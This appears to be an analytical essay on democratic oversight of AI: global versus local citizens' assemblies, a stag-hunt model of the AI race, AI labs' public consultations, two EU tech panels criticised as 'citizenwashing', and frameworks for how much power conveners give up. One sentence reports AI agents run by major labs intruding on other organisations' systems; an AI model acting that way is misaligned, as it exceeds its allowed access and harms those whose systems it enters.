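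Landemore and Tang have long been keener on global deliberation. In a 2023 Fortune article with Sorota, they called for combining local and global deliberation on AI. Their September 2026 proposal followed a public call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow the development of frontier AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours. Landemore and Tang argue that the race continues anyway, because each lab fears its rivals and the American and Chinese governments fear each other.

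### The stag hunt

They compare this to a stag hunt, which game theorists take from Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave and catch a hare. Each would rather share the stag and goes after a hare only if he stops trusting the others. The stag stands for frontier AI development slow enough to be made safe, and the hare for a temporary lead.

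Some invented payoffs for one country show why trust matters:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If a country thinks its rival will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Slowing down is better once p exceeds two-thirds. Strong enough evidence that the rival will slow down can therefore lead the country to cooperate without anyone forcing it. If this model is right, it answers Chwalisz and Verhulst's complaint that no global authority has "teeth".

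If the 3 were a 5, leading alone would be better than a shared slowdown, and racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. That would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which reassurance achieves nothing and slowing down together requires enforcement.

President Trump talks as though he were in the second situation. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters in September 2026, according to *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026). He may partly be bargaining. The American public seems to see it differently. In five polls that year, each with different wording, between 55% and 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. A global assembly might make racing politically riskier by showing what people want after hearing about both China and safety. But the polls had not changed the administration's position, and an assembly with about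 four American members might not either.

Even in a true stag hunt, the assembly would have to reassure each side that the others will cooperate. Landemore and Tang say this takes verification and a witness whom all sides find credible. Amodei and Altman have promised outside evaluators employee-like access to their systems, but a rival government has little reason to trust evaluators whom the labs bring in and who apply the labs' own risk thresholds. Landemore and Tang think a global assembly, independent of labs and governments, could be that witness.

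A global citizens' assembly would probably be poor at inspecting AI labs. Its members could not detect a secret training run, so they would depend on evaluators for their facts. If they met only every few weeks, a cheating lab could gain a lead before they reported it. A population-based lottery for 100 seats would also select about 17 or 18 Chinese members and four Americans, and the US government might reasonably ask how freely people living under the Chinese government could speak. Giving each country the same number of seats would ease the worry about imbalance, but not the one about whether members could speak freely.

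An assembly could contribute more by setting the risk thresholds, so that labs no longer judge themselves by their own, and by choosing who appoints the inspectors. Permanent technical staff would do the monitoring. This arrangement might make a verification scheme more credible to the public, and perhaps to smaller countries. But the scheme would still need the two governments that matter most to admit the inspectors, and an assembly could not compel them to do so.

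### Local uses or the frontier

The choice between local assemblies and a global one depends on which decisions matter most. If AI affects people mainly through how schools, hospitals, police forces and employers use it, Chwalisz's local assemblies are close to the decisions that matter. Their slowness is tolerable because institutions can wait before buying AI systems. But if the pace at which labs build more capable models matters more, many local assemblies could reach sensible conclusions without affecting that pace.

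Events in 2026 give some support to the second view. Hendrix notes that AI agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' systems. A town's rules about which tools to buy do not protect it from an agent someone else runs. But a complete halt to frontier AI development would leave today's models in use, and Snohomish County would still have to decide what to do about its licence-plate cameras.

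Chwalisz has a workable proposal for the cameras. Her idea of assemblies for EU policy comes closest of anything in her programme to addressing frontier AI, because EU law can bind companies that sell AI in Europe wherever they are based. She and Verhulst gave the idea only a few lines and did not say whether such an assembly should consider how fast labs may develop AI.

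## Control by conveners and funders

Whoever convenes an EU assembly on AI can shape the result without interfering with the vote. Suppose an education ministry wants facial recognition in its schools. It could ask an assembly how schools should use the cameras, so that members never discuss whether to have them. It could invite the manufacturer and a head teacher who likes the system, but nobody who has studied the system's errors. If it allowed only two weekends, members would have no time to call other witnesses. The ministry could then act on the recommendations it liked and drop the others.

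Chwalisz accepts that conveners have this power. She told Stefanotti that the framing of an issue either opens up or closes down the problem, and that the choice of evidence is one of the most crucial parts of the design. She raises the objection herself against AI labs that consult the public.

### Public input at the AI labs

In her FARI speech, as DemocracyNext summarises it, Chwalisz described three limits of these consultations. The labs set the agenda, which often leaves out key questions. The results are only advisory. The methods also fall short of democratic standards, with online-only formats, narrow samples, filters that exclude people who know little about AI, and unclear impact. She asked whether a process commissioned by the organisation it is supposed to govern can be genuine oversight, or whether it is a sophisticated form of "legitimacy-seeking".

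Landemore reports that nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries took part in Meta's first Community Forum in 2022, which the company ran with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team. They met online in small groups to discuss harassment on Meta's virtual-reality platform. Meta held two more forums, in 2023 and 2024, on generative AI, each with more than 1,000 people from several countries. Participants considered how open chatbots should be with users, how they should handle cultural differences and how long companies should keep data. These questions matter, but they are about the behaviour of products that Meta had already decided to build. According to *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman et al., 2025), two of whose authors work at Meta, the AI forums only inform the company's policy and product decisions. It is hard to identify a particular decision that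 changed as a result.

In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme funded ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to build prototypes for collecting public views on the use of AI. It therefore tested methods of consultation and did not put a decision about OpenAI's own models to the public. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what OpenAI could have done with its reach.

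Anthropic's experiment had the clearest effect on a model. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to suggest and rate principles for an AI system to follow. Anthropic removed duplicates, reworded the principles slightly and trained a research model on them. According to Landemore, this model's answers were less biased in some areas than those of a model trained on the company's own principles. Ovadya and colleagues say that Anthropic later used one of the public's principles to train a model it released.

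Anthropic did not make this its normal method. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Landemore says a small internal team wrote it, with input from the model and a handful of outside experts. In 2025 the company had interviewed Claude users about how they used AI and what they hoped for from it. This research was useful, but it gave the users no say over the constitution.

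This record supports Chwalisz on the agenda and on the advisory results. Her criticism of the methods is harder to apply to every case, since Meta's first forum involved many countries and real discussion in small groups. Her closing question may also pose too sharp a choice. Ovadya and colleagues openly recommend democratic processes to companies as a source of legitimacy, and argue that they cost much less than forced reorganisation or a loss of public trust. Governments want legitimacy from their assemblies too. A more useful test, which none of the three labs' processes passes, is whether the process could produce an answer that disadvantages the convener and whether the convener would then have to accept it.

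Ovadya and colleagues argue for working with companies anyway, because labs know more about their systems and can act faster than regulators, and because some governments are undemocratic. These are good reasons for a lab to consult the public more often, but a consultation run by the lab still does not count as oversight of the lab.

### Landemore's use of the labs' platforms

The opening consultation in Landemore's three-tier plan would run on these companies' own platforms. She chose them for their reach. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026, and she argues that no government or international body has ever had two-way contact with so many people.

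Chwalisz recognises that if one lab's model turned everyone's answers into a draft constitution, outsiders would have no independent record to check it against. She would have several models work on the draft in dialogue, because their disagreements might leave a record of positions taken and abandoned. Interpretability tools, which examine what happens inside a model, could provide another check. She also wants the United Nations to convene the final global assembly, so that the tech companies that began the process do not end up controlling it.

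Using several models might well expose a slanted summary. It would help less if the labs left out an awkward question, because all the models would work from answers to the same questions. Landemore concedes that a small number of labs would still control the models, so most of the protection has to come from the later stages, which she says still lack a mandate. Chwalisz's three limits would all apply to the opening consultation, although she has not applied them to it.

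### Two panels run by public authorities

Chwalisz prefers public bodies as conveners, but they can steer a discussion too. In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, Petit and Oleart (2026) studied two citizens' panels on technology. They attended every session, spoke to organisers and participants, grouped the recommendations by theme and sorted the invited experts by employer. They concluded that both panels were "citizenwashing", meaning they created an appearance of public involvement while ruling out any serious use of what people said.

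The European Commission convened the first panel, on virtual worlds, in 2023. It brought together 150 people from across the EU for three weekends, one of them online, and asked them what should guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds". That wording excluded the question of whether the EU should support virtual worlds at all. Missions Publiques, a consultancy that helped to organise the panel, had lobbied the Commission for a panel on technology before the Commission chose the topic.

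Commission staff were the largest group of experts, followed by academics and then company representatives and consultants. A director from the carmaker Renault spoke, and the organisers showed a three-minute promotional film about the company's "industrial metaverse" without presenting another view. Members could send questions to a committee of experts, but the answers came at the end of the first weekend, alongside comic replies from an improv theatre group. During the last weekend, one member was still asking for a definition of the metaverse.

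The panel made 23 recommendations. More than a quarter were about research, innovation, development and the labour market, while only one mentioned penalties for companies and only one mentioned binding legislation. When the Commission published its strategy that July, it cited the panel mostly where doing so supported its own arguments.

Belgium's foreign ministry convened the second panel, on AI, in early 2024, during the country's presidency of the Council of the EU. Sixty Belgians met in Brussels for three weekends. They discussed how AI should develop in Europe, its risks and opportunities, and what European governments and companies should focus on over the next five years. The organisers provided no briefing at the start but circulated a list of books and films that included works by the president of Microsoft and the head of Microsoft AI. More than 40 experts took part, mostly from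 research, consulting and business, and none from trade unions or digital rights groups.

In a session on AI and defence, a member pointed out that speakers kept mentioning Ukraine but not Israel's use of AI against Palestinians. A moderator interrupted and moved on to someone else, though the expert briefly addressed the point later. The organisers also thought members had been too critical of AI in the early sessions, so they changed the experts for the last one to "re-balance" the discussion. The members' observations mentioned concerns about risk 14 times. Their final visions gave more weight to Europe's competitiveness and private investment.

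The study clearly shows that organisers narrowed the discussion. Its strongest evidence is the change of experts, which the organisers made in response to opinions that members had started to form. The results are weaker evidence, because members might have favoured investment even if they had also heard from trade unions, and there was no comparison panel to test this. Petit and Oleart accept that agreement with existing policy is not a problem in itself, but they find it suspicious when companies have lobbied heavily for that policy. They describe the outcome as serving big tech, by which they mean Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon. Yet much of what they report is about making Europe less dependent on foreign firms, which those companies may not want, so it is less clear who gained from the narrower discussion.

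Petit and Oleart also object more generally that panels like these rest on a narrow idea of democracy. The organisers separate individuals from the parties, unions and campaign groups that normally fight over policy, and encourage them to agree. A worker who fears losing her job to AI takes part as one resident among 60, without an organisation that could bargain or strike afterwards. Better facilitation would not solve this. Inviting unions as witnesses would improve the evidence but leave them outside the decision.

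Chwalisz does not seem to have replied to the study, though she agrees with part of its criticism. DemocracyNext says she argued in the FARI speech for sharing power over the agenda rather than "rubber-stamping decisions that have already been made". The two panels matter for her programme because their convener would probably also convene the EU-wide assemblies she and Verhulst suggested.

### The safeguards

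DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly*, a chapter of its manual for organisers, recommends dividing the work. The convener provides the money and the mandate. A separate operator, at arm's length from the convener, runs the lottery and the sessions. A content group of experts with different views prepares the evidence, and the organisers publish its membership. An oversight group, for example from a university, can step in if the members and the convener clash. Chwalisz also wants members to be able to demand more information.

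The manual leaves an important gap because the project team that sets up the content group includes the convener's representatives. A government could therefore help choose the people who choose the witnesses. It would be safer to let the oversight group appoint the content group, or to let assembly members call a fixed number of witnesses themselves.

Both of the panels that Petit and Oleart studied had outside operators, and Missions Publiques was experienced, having organised France's climate convention. The EU panel also had an expert committee that answered members' questions, but the answers were of little use when they came after members had begun drafting. So a convener can follow much of the recommended structure and still run a one-sided discussion.

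Operators also have a reason to keep conveners happy, since conveners hire them. Petit and Oleart say that firms selling these services have lobbied for more panels, and that one stream of EU research funding gave more than €25 million to projects on deliberative democracy between 2023 and 2025. Even an honest consultancy may hesitate to tell a ministry that its question is loaded if it hopes for the next contract.

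DemocracyNext's *Foundation Details* states that the organization itself accepts a limited number of paid advisory projects, and only if the client commits to quality standards and to making assemblies permanent. It also takes individual donations, but most of its money comes from grants, which provided €743,514 of its €811,714 income in 2025, or about 92%. Its current funders are the Quadrivium, Rockefeller, V.K. Rasmussen and Evens foundations, along with anonymous donors. The 2025 list also included the National Endowment for Democracy, the Nordic Council of Ministers, and project partners such as cities and museums. Neither list names an AI lab. The lists cannot show whether any funder influenced DemocracyNext's views, and there is no evidence here that any did.

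### Permanent assemblies in Ostbelgien and Paris

Chwalisz prefers permanent assemblies partly because they can let someone other than the convener choose the question. Ostbelgien, a region of about 80,000 people, set up a Permanent Citizens' Council in 2019. Its 24 members mainly choose the topic for each year's citizens' assembly. A council like this could ask an assembly whether schools should use facial recognition at all, even if the government would rather discuss how schools should use it. But the regional parliament can still reject the assembly's recommendations.

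Paris has gone further in acting on an assembly's results. Chwalisz describes the city's permanent assembly in an essay for Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues' *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. The city wrote the assembly into its council's rules in 2021. In the 2023–24 cycle, members developed 43 ideas on homelessness, then met politicians and civil servants in three workshops to turn them into a bill with 20 measures. The members approved the bill unanimously, and the council adopted it in summer 2024. According to Chwalisz, no major political body had turned an assembly's own bill directly into law before.

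The workshops address a common problem, which is that officials ignore reports they had no part in. They also let officials influence the text before the vote. Some of the 23 missing ideas probably duplicated existing work or were merged with others, and some may have been the ones the city liked least. Chwalisz says the workshops did more than cut ideas, but she helped design the Paris assembly, so she is not a neutral witness. She also lists the mayor's strong support among the reasons for the assembly's success. A less supportive council could vote down the next bill, or presumably remove the assembly from its rules.

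Arrangements like these are still uncommon. The OECD's *Innovative citizen participation* counts 41 institutionalised cases in 2023, up from 22 in 2020, most of them local or regional. Its database held 733 cases in all.

### How often authorities act on recommendations

DemocracyNext reports that public authorities implemented more than half of the recommendations in 76% of the cases "for which there was clear evidence". This seems to answer the worry that conveners ignore results. Chwalisz and her co-founder produced the figure at the OECD, where their 2020 study gathered nearly 300 cases.

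The 76% figure means little because DemocracyNext does not say how many cases had clear evidence. Suppose 100 cases out of 300 did (the 100 is invented). Authorities would have implemented most of the recommendations in 76 of them, and the outcomes of the other 200 cases would be unknown. The true share could be anywhere from 25%, if all the unknown cases fell short, to 92%, if they all succeeded. It is probably below 76%, because authorities have more reason to publicise reports they acted on than reports they dropped. DemocracyNext calls implementation "elusive" to measure, since it can take years and authorities do not report on it consistently.

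The figure also treats all recommendations alike. A city that puts up ten signs and refuses to close one road has implemented ten of eleven recommendations, even if the members cared mostly about the road.

A high implementation rate also doesn't show that the members had any influence. A government can steer an assembly towards things it already plans to do, then implement nearly all of the recommendations. The Commission's panel on virtual worlds might score quite well on this measure. To detect influence, researchers would have to record the authority's plans beforehand and count the recommendations that changed them.

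### Measuring how much power a convener gives up

Ovadya and colleagues offer a better way to compare assemblies. Their Democracy Levels framework borrows the idea of the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars, and asks which parts of a decision the existing authority has handed over:

| Level | What the authority hands over |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | It hears recommendations on a question it chose, and interprets them as it likes |
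| 2 | It receives a finished decision, which takes effect unless it uses a veto procedure fixed in advance |
| 3 | It must carry out the decision if that is feasible |
| 4 | Binding processes start automatically under set conditions, such as the release of a new model |
| 5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how to use such processes |

The framework puts Anthropic's 2023 experiment and Meta's forums on AI at about level 1. Anthropic could have reached level 2 by setting in advance how it would edit the public's principles and on what grounds it could reject them. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on individual posts, reaches level 4 for those rulings, but Meta did not design it to represent the public. So a process's level has to be considered alongside its quality. Ovadya and colleagues warn that binding an organisation to a badly made decision can be risky.

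Paris is harder to place on the scale. Its members produce a finished text, as at level 2, but the text takes effect only if the council votes for it, which reverses the level 2 default. Ostbelgien's citizens choose the topic, a power found mostly at the framework's highest levels, but their results are not binding. The two assemblies have gained different powers, which a single scale does not show.

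The level is also a poor guide to how much is at stake. A lab could promise to obey an assembly on the tone of its chatbot's jokes and reach level 3 for that question, while keeping every decision about which models to release. Ovadya and colleagues allow for this by rating each area of decision separately. Anyone who quotes a lab's level should say what the public was allowed to decide.

### When the convener can ignore the result

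A balanced committee and an independent operator make it harder for a convener to steer an assembly, but they cannot stop the convener from ignoring the assembly's report. DemocracyNext concedes that it is not always possible to hold the convener to account, but says that the quality of the recommendations carries considerable weight. This is plausible for an elected government, which may lose votes if it dismisses a careful report without good reasons. It is less plausible for a lab, because a lab has no voters and most of its customers will never read the report.

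Making the results binding would solve that problem, but a lab that had promised to obey an assembly would have more reason to ask it something harmless. Members would therefore also need power over the question, which would give a few unelected people a great deal of authority over everyone else. DemocracyNext has even asked, as a thought experiment, what replacing elected institutions with bodies chosen by lottery would look like. Lafont and Urbinati's objection would apply in full to such a system.

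Chwalisz's stated preference is more modest. She told Stefanotti that other places should move in the direction of Paris, where elected politicians keep the final vote. She has not said how this would work for AI labs, but her principles suggest that a permanent assembly could choose its own question about frontier AI and draft a bill with officials. Parliament could then pass the bill, and the labs would have to comply, or reject it. Parliament might still ignore the assembly's members, but voters could judge it for that.
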